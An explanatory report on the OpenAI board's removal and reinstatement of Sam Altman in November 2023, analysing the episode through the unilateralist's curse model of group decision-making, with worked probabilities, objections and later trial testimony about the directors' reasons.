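# The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman in November 2023 and the unilateralist's curse

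## OpenAI's board and the five days in outline

OpenAI is the American AI company that makes ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023, its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a co-founder. Four of the six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and gave the public almost no further explanation. Nearly all the employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. By the night of Tuesday 21 November, Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were losing their seats.

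The unilateralist's curse is a model in which several well-meaning agents can each take an action alone, and the action is taken too often because the most optimistic agent decides for everyone. Altman's removal brings the model to mind because a few people who believed they were protecting OpenAI's mission took a drastic step after consulting almost nobody, and the step failed within five days.

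### A charity that controlled a company

OpenAI began as a charity. Its founding papers, which it sent to the California attorney general with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), created a Delaware nonprofit in December 2015. The nonprofit had no shares, and no private person could profit from its income. By 2019 its leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power. Donations reached only $130.5 million in all, according to *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter by legal scholars, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees.

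In the announcement *OpenAI LP*, OpenAI (2019) called its solution a "capped-profit" company. This was a subsidiary in which investors and employees could hold stakes, with a ceiling on what each stake could earn. For first-round investors the ceiling was 100 times the money they put in, so someone who invested $1 million could receive at most $100 million. Anything above the ceiling belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

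Two law professors and the director of a UCLA centre on philanthropy and nonprofits traced OpenAI's legal structure from tax filings and OpenAI's own descriptions in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024). The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., was the sole owner of a small management company, OpenAI GP LLC. That company ran both the partnership in which employees and outside investors held their capped stakes and OpenAI LLC, which the partnership and Microsoft owned between them. Aprill and her co-authors infer from the tax filings that the nonprofit's own ownership interest was half or less. Its control therefore depended on the right to manage the business rather than on majority ownership. The contracts gave that right to the nonprofit's management company, and so ultimately to the nonprofit's board.

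Microsoft initially invested $1 billion under these terms, and its total investment had passed $13 billion by 2024, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. The largest part came in the deal that OpenAI (2023) announced that January in *OpenAI and Microsoft extend partnership*. OpenAI described the amount only as "multi-billion", but a Harvard Law Review chapter, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, puts it at $10 billion.

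Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board. Sources differ on how much of OpenAI it owned. Aprill and her co-authors give 49 percent of OpenAI LLC, but in a statement that Fortune (2023) printed in December, a Microsoft spokesperson said that the company owned no portion of OpenAI and only had a right to a share of its profits. Both may describe the same contract, and Microsoft had a motive to choose the narrower description, since British competition authorities were looking into the relationship at the time. On either description, Microsoft had no vote on who ran OpenAI. It got a non-voting observer on the board only after Altman's return.

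OpenAI replaced this structure in October 2025, when the capped-profit company became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors. At the time of the change, the foundation held 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft held roughly 27 percent.

### Whom the directors served

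OpenAI's directors had a duty to the nonprofit's purpose, which was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. They did not answer to shareholders who could vote them out, as directors of an ordinary company do. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", it wrote in its Charter, a statement of principles for both the nonprofit and the company. A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own.

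In May 2023, six months before his dismissal, Altman told the Senate that every director had to act to further OpenAI's mission and that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors" (*Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*).

Investors had agreed to this in writing. OpenAI's paperwork warned them, in a large purple box, that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to try. The operating agreement of OpenAI LLC, which Aprill and her co-authors quote, advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* went further, stating that the nonprofit could override any for-profit interest and even cancel the company's obligations to equity holders. A decision did not breach the directors' duty merely because it cost investors money.

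The investors also had few means of fighting such a decision. They had no say in governance and couldn't vote the directors out, as Fortune (2023) pointed out during the crisis. Because humanity cannot go to court, the power to enforce the duty on its behalf lay with the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI had incorporated, and California, where it held its assets.

### The people

Six people sat on the board at the start of November 2023, three of them from inside OpenAI.

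Three of the directors had co-founded OpenAI. Sam Altman was its chief executive, Greg Brockman was its president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist.

The other three did not work at OpenAI and held no equity in it. Adam D'Angelo ran Quora, a question-and-answer website, and had earlier made his fortune at Facebook and similar companies. Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. Helen Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies technology policy. D'Angelo and McCauley had been on the board since at least March 2019, when OpenAI published a list of its members. Toner joined later.

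Toner and McCauley both had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Some of its members and funders work on the risks of AI.

Mira Murati was not a director, but the succession plan depended on her. She had worked at Tesla and then at the sensor company Leap Motion before joining OpenAI in 2018, and as chief technology officer she led its research, product and safety work.

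The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, both venture capitalists, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, all left that year, and the remaining directors did not fill their seats. With six members, a majority required four votes instead of five. All three who left were outsiders, so the board went from six outsiders and three employees to three of each. Altman had told the Senate in May that the board "remains majority independent". By November this was no longer true, if "independent" means not employed by OpenAI. Removing Altman and Brockman left three outsiders among the four directors, which is why the announcement of 17 November could describe the board as mostly independent.

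### What a majority could do without notice

The bylaws that OpenAI adopted in January 2016 did not let a majority of the board do whatever it liked without warning anybody, though they are often summarized that way.

Under these bylaws, the directors are both the board, which manages the corporation, and its only "members", who in most associations are a wider group that elects the board. The directors elect themselves and each other, set the number of seats, and are the only people who can amend the bylaws.

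The directors' sweeping power comes from their role as members. Members can remove any director at any time, with or without cause, and can do so by written consent, without a meeting or prior notice to anyone. The consent needs as many signatures as the motion would need votes if every member voted, which is four on a board of six.

The directors have less freedom when they act as a board. A board meeting requires notice to every director, 48 hours ahead by telephone or electronic message or four days ahead by post. The board can act without a meeting only if all the directors consent in writing. These stricter rules apply when the board dismisses an officer such as the chief executive. It may do so with or without cause, subject to any rights in the officer's employment contract.

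Together, the two sets of rules still let four directors dismiss a chief executive without warning, even one who sits on the board. Acting as members, the four first sign a paper removing him from the board, along with anyone else who might object. They are now the whole board, so their written consent is unanimous, and they can sign a second paper removing him as chief executive. The result on 17 November fits this sequence, since *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (OpenAI, 2023) named Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner as the entire board. But the announcement contains nothing about procedure, so the sequence is inferred from the clauses and may not match what the directors signed.

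Four was also the minimum number of directors needed to remove Altman. Unless he or Brockman signed, any one of the four could have stopped the removal by refusing to sign, so the three independent directors could not have removed him without Sutskever.

The 2016 bylaws may not have still been in force in 2023. They allow no more than seven directors, but OpenAI listed eight in March 2019, so the directors had probably amended the bylaws by then. Also, under the original certificate of incorporation the corporation has no members, which is hard to reconcile with bylaws that make every director a member. The removal clauses may have remained unchanged until 2023, but the 2016 document isn't enough to establish that.

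### The five days

Accounts differ by a day on both when the episode began and when it ended. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a later summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, dates the directors' vote to Thursday 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend*, a timeline compiled as events unfolded, puts the firing at 3:28 p.m. Eastern time on Friday the 17th. Most likely, the directors voted on one day and told Altman the next. Brockman was not on the call. The directors removed him as chair the same day but meant him to stay on as an employee. He quit later that afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*.

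The directors had named Murati interim chief executive, but she worked to bring Altman back. After two days they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, as DeepLearning.AI recounted in *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. *What is OpenAI*, published in the software engineering newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, dates the agreement on Altman's return to Tuesday night. That was 21 November in San Francisco but already the 22nd on the East Coast, which is why sources give both dates.

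| Date (2023) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fri 17 November | The board announces Altman's removal | OpenAI |
| Fri 17 November | Murati becomes interim chief executive | OpenAI |
| Fri 17 November, later | Brockman resigns from the company | TheWrap |
| Sun 19 November | Shear replaces Murati as interim chief executive | *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* |
| Mon 20 November | Microsoft, which has offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, confirms that it is ready to hire all of OpenAI's staff | The Pragmatic Engineer |
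| Mon 20 November | More than 700 of roughly 750 employees sign a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigns and Altman and Brockman return | Fortune |
| Tue 21 to Wed 22 November | The board agrees to Altman's return as chief executive; D'Angelo stays as a director, and Bret Taylor, formerly of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers join him | The Pragmatic Engineer; Aprill and colleagues |

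## What the unilateralist's curse says and when it applies

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the curse and proposes a remedy. In one of its examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne strain of HIV. Publishing the discovery could help others prepare defences, but it could also help someone make a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. The others' caution made no difference because one person was enough to release the information.

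### The model

Suppose that N people can each take an action whose true value is V, which is positive if the action would do more good than harm and negative if the reverse is true. They all want the action to happen only if V is positive. Each person's estimate of V equals V plus a random error, and they act if their estimate is above zero. The errors are independent, and each is as likely to be positive as negative.

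To find the chance that somebody acts, write F(x) for the chance that a person's error is no greater than x. A person holds back when V plus the error is zero or less. That happens when the error is no greater than −V, so the chance of holding back is F(−V). Because the errors are independent, the chance that all N people hold back is F(−V) multiplied by itself N times. In every other case at least one person acts:

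P(at least one acts) = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

When V is negative, this is the chance that the group does something harmful by mistake. If errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and V = −1, one person deciding alone makes the mistake 16 percent of the time. The chance rises to 58 percent with five people who can each act, and to 82 percent with ten. *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier draft by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), includes a proof that the chance approaches certainty as N grows, unless errors have a maximum size that is too small for anybody to mistake the action for a good one.

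These people are unbiased, meaning their estimates are right on average, and the average of a large group's estimates would be very accurate. But whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of ten estimates tends to be further above the truth than the highest of three.

The same effect occurs in auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. Suppose several companies bid for an oil field that is worth the same to all of them, and each makes its own estimate of the oil. The company with the highest estimate bids the most and wins, but it has probably overestimated. The winner of an auction bears the loss itself, whereas in the unilateralist's curse everybody bears the loss caused by someone who was trying to serve the common good.

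People fall for the auction version of the curse, at least in the laboratory. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reproduces results from a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman, in which buyers made offers to a seller. When buyers had to allow for what the seller's acceptance revealed about the item, they bid 3.78 on average, although a fully rational buyer would have bid about 3. In a version where they did not have to allow for this, the average bid was 2.03 and the rational bid about 2. So the buyers could work out a sensible bid, but they overpaid when they also had to consider what winning implied about the item.

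### The conditions

The unilateralist's curse applies only when four conditions hold, though the last is a matter of degree. A bad decision by a few people is not by itself an example of the curse.

The unilateralist's curse applies only when the people involved have the same aim. If they want different things, the one who acts may have judged the consequences correctly and simply prefer them. More humility about that estimate won't resolve a conflict of interests.

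The unilateralist's curse applies only when any one member of a group can act whatever the others think. The relevant number is how many people could act, including those who considered it and decided against it. Those who decided against it are easy to overlook afterwards because they did nothing.

The decision-makers' errors must be independent. If they all rely on the same report, adding more people doesn't add more chances of an unusually high estimate of the action's value.

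Finally, the curse is strongest when the action is hard to undo. Bostrom and his co-authors say it also affects reversible actions, in a milder form. People waste effort reversing them, the damage may come before anyone notices, and those who disagree may repeatedly do and undo the same thing, wasting a lot of resources.

The model also assumes that the action is worth the same whoever takes it. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning for AI systems that may deserve moral consideration, points out that this is rarely true in practice. People with poor judgment are more likely to act when they shouldn't and to carry out the action badly. Real cases can therefore turn out worse than the formula suggests.

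Bostrom and his co-authors give several historical examples. The clearest is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. In another example, the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it in 1979. Only four governments were thought to know the mechanism, and each had kept it secret. The magazine's staff believed that secrecy was feeding the Cold War. Bostrom and his co-authors say it may be too soon to judge whether publication was a mistake.

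These cases illustrate the curse but don't show how common it is. A harmful action by one person is also weak evidence of the curse, because people sometimes make the same mistake when no one else is able to act. To attribute the action to the curse, one has to show that others could have acted and chose not to.

### When any one person can block

The same mathematics applies in reverse when everyone has to agree. The member with the lowest estimate of an action's value then decides whether the group acts, so the group misses good actions instead of taking bad ones. Bostrom and his co-authors illustrate this with the Norse myth in which the god Baldr could return from the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he stayed there.

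"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" uses the United Nations Security Council as a modern example, because any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. The model doesn't cover vetoes cast out of national interest. But when the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements in 2011, it argued that the resolution would hinder peace talks, which is a claim about the common good. If all five members judge a proposal honestly but one underestimates its value badly enough, that member will veto it.

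A unanimity rule is therefore a way of exchanging one error for another. It stops nearly all bad actions and also many good ones.

Even this assumes that people vote according to their own estimates, and a unanimity rule gives them a reason not to. A juror's vote to convict matters only if all the other jurors also vote to convict. A juror who realizes this may conclude that the others have probably seen good evidence, and vote to convict despite having doubts. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) modeled such jurors and found that unanimity could make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and that wrongful convictions could even become more likely as the jury grew.

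*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested this on groups of three and six people. Under unanimity, many participants did vote for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. The groups' decisions matched the theory less well than the individuals' votes did.

### A worked example with four people

The table applies the model to four people, the number of directors who voted to remove Altman. Its figures were calculated for this report, not taken from the paper. The errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so when V = −1, the action's harm equals the size of a typical error.

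| True value of the action | Any one of the four can act | All four must agree | All four rely on one shared signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = −1 (harmful) | 49.9% | 0.06% | 15.9% |
| V = +1 (beneficial) | 99.9% | 50.1% | 84.1% |

*Chance that the action happens.*

The first column shows the unilateralist's curse. Each person has a 15.9 percent chance of mistaking the harmful action for a good one, and with four people the chance that at least one does so is just under half. (Bostrom and his co-authors slightly overstate this when they say it passes 50 percent at four people.) Good actions are almost never missed, because all four people would have to underestimate them.

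The second column shows the opposite case. The group takes a harmful action only if four people separately make the same mistake, which happens about one time in 1,600. But the group also fails to take a good action half the time.

In the third column, the four people all see the same estimate, perhaps because they read the same document and have no other information. They always agree, so the result is the same as if one person had decided, whether any one of them can act alone or all four must consent. This removes the curse, but it also removes the protection of requiring unanimity. A harmful action is 250 times as likely to get four votes as when the four judged independently.

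Most real groups fall somewhere between the second and third columns, because their members share some evidence and have some of their own. The more they share, the less their agreement proves. *When Consensus Acquits* points out that the usual mathematical treatment of verdicts assumes that judges see independent evidence, so each extra vote to convict makes guilt more likely. That stops being true if someone may have captured the whole court, since a captured court is hardest to tell from an honest one when it is unanimous. The paper's example is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant when every judge voted to convict.

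Requiring agreement from more than one person, but not from everyone, works better than letting anyone act alone or requiring unanimity. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* treats the curse as one end of a scale from "anyone can act" to "everyone must agree", and gives the example of an action that any two people can take together. With four independent people and V = −1, the chance of the harmful action is 49.9 percent if one person is enough, 12.1 percent if it takes two and 1.4 percent if it takes three. The chance of the good action is 98.6 percent if it takes two people, 87.9 percent if it takes three and 50.1 percent if it takes all four.

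### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity" for people in this situation. The principle is that each person should become less willing to act alone, or to block alone, by the amount that would remove the group's bias if everybody did the same. The paper describes three ways of following it.

People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If the four people in the example average their independent estimates and act on the result, they take the harmful action 2.3 percent of the time and the good one 97.7 percent, which is better than under any of the voting rules. Averaging helps only because each person has separate evidence. If they all start from the same signal, the figures stay at 15.9 and 84.1 percent however long they talk.

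Sometimes people can't talk to each other, either because they don't know who else could act or because the information is dangerous to spread, as with the HIV strain. People also keep disagreeing after they have heard all the same facts.

Someone who can't consult the others can still consider what being the only person in favour would suggest about their own estimate. In an auction, a sensible bidder bids below their own estimate of the item's value because winning suggests that the estimate was too high. Similarly, someone considering a risky action can require a higher estimate of its value before going ahead.

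Bostrom and his co-authors calculate how much higher the threshold for acting should be when harmful and beneficial actions are equally common. With two people, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only on an estimate above 1. If the four people in the table all followed this rule, the chance of the harmful action would fall from 49.9 percent to about 9 percent, while the good action would still happen about 94 percent of the time. They would not need to communicate, but each would need to know roughly how many others there were.

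The LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* uses this correction to object to how people apply the idea. The curse affects people who simply act on their own impression, and a rational person wouldn't. Suppose that four scientists each have an impression of whether publishing a paper would be good, that good and bad are equally likely beforehand, and that each impression is right 75 percent of the time. On its own, one scientist's favourable impression makes publishing 75 percent likely to be good. But her choice matters only if the other three stay silent, and if they are acting on their impressions, their silence means that all three were unfavourable. One favourable impression against three unfavourable ones leaves only a 10 percent chance that publishing is good, so she should stay silent too.

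This reasoning fails if everybody follows it, because the others would then stay silent whatever they thought, and she could learn nothing from their silence. Instead, each scientist with a favourable impression should publish only some of the time, with a probability of about 15 percent if there are 15 scientists. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, had already proved a general version of this result. If people are identical, can't communicate, and all follow the best strategy they could share, none of them can improve the outcome by departing from it alone.

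Being rational in this way reduces the problem but does not solve it. By the post's formulas, 15 scientists who act on their impressions will publish a harmful paper 98.7 percent of the time. If they randomize as the theory recommends, they will publish it about 43 percent of the time. A majority vote lowers that to 1.7 percent.

It is also doubtful that many people reason like this. The post cites a study in which companies bid very rationally in American federal auctions, but they were experienced bidders and had a lot of money at stake. The buyers in Holt and Sherman's experiment overpaid. Bostrom and his co-authors think the full calculation will usually be too difficult for people, who rarely have a single number for the value of an action anyway.

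The third way, **deferring to the group**, changes what people do but not what they think. The paper's slogan for it is "comply in action, defy in thought". In principle even an arbitrary rule would work, such as letting only the tallest person decide. Four people who followed that rule would take the harmful action 15.9 percent of the time, the same as a single decision-maker. Nobody is likely to adopt it, though, and it offers no protection if the tallest person has bad judgment.

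More realistically, people can defer to a law or an institution that already has authority over the decision. If there isn't one, they can create a procedure. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. They kept to the agreement until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the research.

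People can also hold a majority vote and abide by it. When they can't hold one, each person can imagine the vote and act only if they expect a majority in favour. This is less reliable, because people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them.

Bostrom and his co-authors discuss who should take part in a vote but leave the question open. One option is to limit the vote to those who could take the action, since they are usually easy to identify. But this can favour the action, because people who thought it was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to do it. It also leaves out those whom the action will affect, who may number in the millions. However, outsiders may lack the information they would need to vote well.

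### Objections

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society already deals with much of the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on for further testing, even if other researchers would have dropped it. Later stages of testing exist to catch dangerous drugs, so stopping early gains little. Markets even depend on people who try things that most others consider worthless. Most of these entrepreneurs will fail, and the curse is a fair warning to each of them, but society benefits from their attempts.

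Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where no such safeguards exist. He gives three kinds of case: very unlikely disasters, areas with weak regulation, and new technologies. Leaded petrol is his example of weak regulation. Governments in the 1920s were poorly equipped to detect and control pollution, so nobody was likely to correct the designers' mistake. He thinks future AI belongs to all three.

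This means the curse applies in far fewer cases. It also gives a practical test: what would happen if the person acting were wrong? If somebody else could easily catch the mistake, there is much less reason to hold back.

A more fundamental objection is that the people who acted alone have often been right. Bostrom and his co-authors admit that it is "not at all clear" that the principle would have done more good than harm if everyone had followed it in the past. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of the officials with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed the result of an imagined vote among them. The 2013 draft also discussed Galileo, who should perhaps have obeyed the Church under this principle. Bostrom and his co-authors called that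 implication embarrassing and left Galileo's case out of the published version.

In *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, Hornbein (2020) treats the admission as the main lesson. He adds the examples of Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Holocaust, Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. He thinks people already face strong pressure not to act alone, because they want to fit in, they are loyal to their friends, and others punish them for dissent. In his view, a general principle of conformity would add to that pressure.

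Some of these examples don't fit the model. Schindler and Tubman did not share an aim with the people who opposed them, so deferring to those people would not have served the common good as Schindler and Tubman saw it. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* made the same point about Galileo and Ellsberg. Many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. Semmelweis is a better example for Hornbein's argument, since other doctors also wanted their patients to live.

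Bostrom and his co-authors also reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. They add that the group whose opinion counts could be wider than the group able to act, and the American public might well have voted for Ellsberg's leak. This second reply defends the principle but also weakens it, because a person who wants to act can nearly always think of some wider group that would approve.

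Their main reply is that the curse could have been real and still have done good overall. If people in the past were far too obedient, a bias towards acting alone would have pushed them closer to the right amount of obedience. That explains the historical record, but it also limits the advice, because removing only the curse would make things worse where people are still too obedient, as the 2013 draft acknowledges. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that scientists may no longer be too obedient, since they now win prizes for originality. Hornbein thinks that the pressure to conform is permanent. Neither side offers measurements, and the answer probably differs between workplaces and professions.

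The 2013 draft contains another objection, which the published version omits. A group that learns to act together becomes more powerful, and some groups should not have more power. For example, if any boss in a criminal cartel can destroy it by leaving, people outside the cartel are better off if a boss who wants to leave doesn't wait for a majority to agree. The bosses may believe that the cartel serves the common good, and so see the principle of conformity as a reason to stay.

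## How four directors came to vote for removal

Whether Altman's removal fits the unilateralist's curse depends on how many people could have acted, who could have stopped them, and what each of them knew firsthand. The directors explained almost none of this in 2023, but did so later under oath because Elon Musk sued OpenAI. Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had funded. *Musk v. Altman* went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

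Sutskever gave a deposition (sworn pretrial testimony) on 1 October 2025 and testified in court on 11 May 2026. The jury also watched recorded depositions by Toner, McCauley and Murati. Sutskever's evidence is the most detailed, but he often couldn't remember who had said what two years earlier. He told the court that his shares in OpenAI were worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. He therefore had a financial reason to speak well of OpenAI and of Altman, who still ran it, so his criticism of Altman deserves somewhat more trust than his criticism of the board.

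### Waiting for a majority

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. He told OpenAI's lawyer that "planning" was the wrong word, because removal had not been feasible until the board changed. He was waiting until most of the directors were not "obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened after several directors left in quick succession. Sutskever couldn't recall which ones, but he was presumably thinking of Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd.

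The four votes of Sutskever and the three independent directors were one short of a majority on the nine-member board, but they became a majority after the departures.

| Board | Votes needed | Votes of Sutskever and the independent directors |
|---|---|---|
| Nine directors, early 2023 | 5 | 4 |
| Six directors, November 2023 | 4 | 4 |
| Five directors, if Toner had left | 3 | 3 |
| Six directors, if an ally of Altman had taken Toner's seat | 4 | 3 |
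| Eight directors, if two allies of Altman had joined the six | 5 | 4 |

*Arithmetic from the majority rule in the 2016 bylaws, if it still applied.*

Zilis might have voted for removal if she had still been on the board, but it is hard to tell. She testified that she and the "entire board" had been extremely concerned when OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling them, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. She also had doubts about a possible deal with Helion, a nuclear energy company that Altman and Brockman had both invested in. Yet after the directors fired Altman, she sent him a message of support.

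### The contest over board seats

The directors had been arguing since at least April 2023 about who should sit on the board. That month, Altman emailed them to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had become too large. D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a product called Poe that used language models from OpenAI and some of its competitors.

According to Toner's deposition, quoted in Heath (2026), *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, Altman's email surprised her because the directors had already agreed that a conflict was excessive only if a director was closely involved with a company that trained its own advanced models. Quora didn't train any. When she pointed this out, Brockman gave another reason, that D'Angelo was both a customer and a director and this was causing communication problems inside OpenAI. Toner persuaded Altman to discuss the problem with D'Angelo before trying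 to remove him.

Toner later learned that Altman had not tried to solve it. He had told D'Angelo only that he disliked Poe's use of models from Anthropic, a rival company founded by former OpenAI employees. She concluded that Altman and Brockman had been looking for an excuse to get D'Angelo off the board because he had become a more active director after seeing a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022.

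The directors also disagreed about whom to add to the board. They considered the AI safety experts Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Altman generally proposed people with a background in commercial start-ups. McCauley said he also favoured Bret Taylor, who joined the board when Altman returned. Toner agreed with a lawyer's suggestion that Altman had been dragging his feet, and said he had contributed significantly to the deadlock.

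Altman also wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to Hurd's political campaign, though he expected Hurd to return to the board. He dropped the idea after Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected. Toner thought that even considering the donation showed a "total disregard for the board's independence".

In October 2023 the argument extended to whether Toner should stay on the board. She had co-written a paper for her centre at Georgetown that criticised OpenAI and contrasted its release of ChatGPT with Anthropic's decision to delay its own chatbot. Sutskever remembered little of the criticism but did remember that the paper praised Anthropic. He thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He talked to Altman about asking Toner to leave the board, and said at least once that he supported the idea.

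Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for a year, yet he was prepared to lose Toner, one of the people whose votes he would need. Her departure would have left five board members, and Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley could still have formed a majority, at least until Altman filled the empty seat. But there is no sign that Sutskever was counting votes in this way. He hadn't had much contact with Toner in 2023 before they discussed Altman, and he may not yet have thought of her as an ally.

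Removing Toner would also have taken four votes. With Toner opposed, Altman needed Brockman, Sutskever and either D'Angelo or McCauley. McCauley testified that Altman had misrepresented her as saying that Toner should obviously leave the board, and that this was one of the incidents behind his dismissal. It may have mattered so much because anyone who believed McCauley had said this would have thought she would be the fourth vote.

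OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, tried to show that Toner had ties to Anthropic. Sutskever vaguely knew that Toner had once been associated with Open Philanthropy, a large funder linked to effective altruism. He believed Holden Karnofsky had been too, and confirmed that Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, who was at Anthropic with her brother Dario. He also recalled that Toner was the director most in favour of merging with Anthropic when the idea came up the weekend after the removal. This is weak evidence of a motive for the vote, because OpenAI was in crisis by that weekend and a director could have supported a merger as a way out without having wanted one beforehand.

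### From complaints to a request for screenshots

The earliest written complaints in the case came from Murati. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document dated 30 September 2022, more than a year before the vote, which she apparently shared with Altman. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing chaos, and that staff kept having to change priorities. She asked Altman to bring his concerns about her work to her so that she wouldn't hear about them from others. She also objected to his view that it didn't matter how OpenAI reached a target of $100 million in revenue.

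Sutskever told the court that he and Murati discussed Altman's behaviour "for a long time" and eventually discussed removing him. The independent directors became involved in autumn 2023. Toner said that it began for her when Sutskever approached her and confided some of his concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Her account is consistent with Sutskever's deposition, in which he described a conversation with her about Altman's management, followed by discussions with all three independent directors.

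Murati also spoke to the independent directors herself. Toner testified that these conversations were a significant factor in their decision, and complained that Murati afterwards seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her own team this. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an account based on a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, adds that Murati, Toner and Sutskever began documenting what Altman did.

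Sutskever wrote his memo because the independent directors asked him to. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, though it might have come from all three, and he remembered D'Angelo asking whether he had screenshots. He had already told them that Altman lied and set executives against each other. They wanted material to support that accusation, which is a narrower request than asking him to help find out whether it was true.

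It is less clear how long he spent collecting this material. Reuters reported that he told the court he had spent about a year gathering evidence, and Observer also reported that he compiled it during the year before the removal. In his deposition, he said that he had been thinking about removal for a year, but that he collected the screenshots at the directors' request. He may have kept notes earlier. But the deposition is a verbatim record and the court reports are paraphrases, so it seems more likely that he compiled the memo itself over a shorter period.

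### What the memo contained

Sutskever's memo was 52 pages long. He sent it only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, in a disappearing email, because he worried about leaks. On the first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and of weakening his executives and turning them against each other. When asked, Sutskever said he thought "termination" was what the directors should have done about it.

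Eddy took him through several of its sections. One was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason was Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, and the DSB was the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed risky OpenAI models before release. The dispute was about whether GPT-4 Turbo had to go through that review.

Another section, "Pitting People Against Each Other", gave examples from before the Amodeis left OpenAI. In "Daniela versus Mira", Altman had supposedly set Daniela Amodei against Murati. In "Dario versus Greg, Ilya", Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired. Sutskever complained that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected these conditions. He told Eddy that he thought they were unfair overall and that Altman should have refused them outright.

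A section called "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback" was about how Altman treated Murati after she criticised him. The memo also included a longer account involving Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, in which Altman had allegedly lied, undermined both Murati and Sutskever, and set Pachocki against Sutskever.

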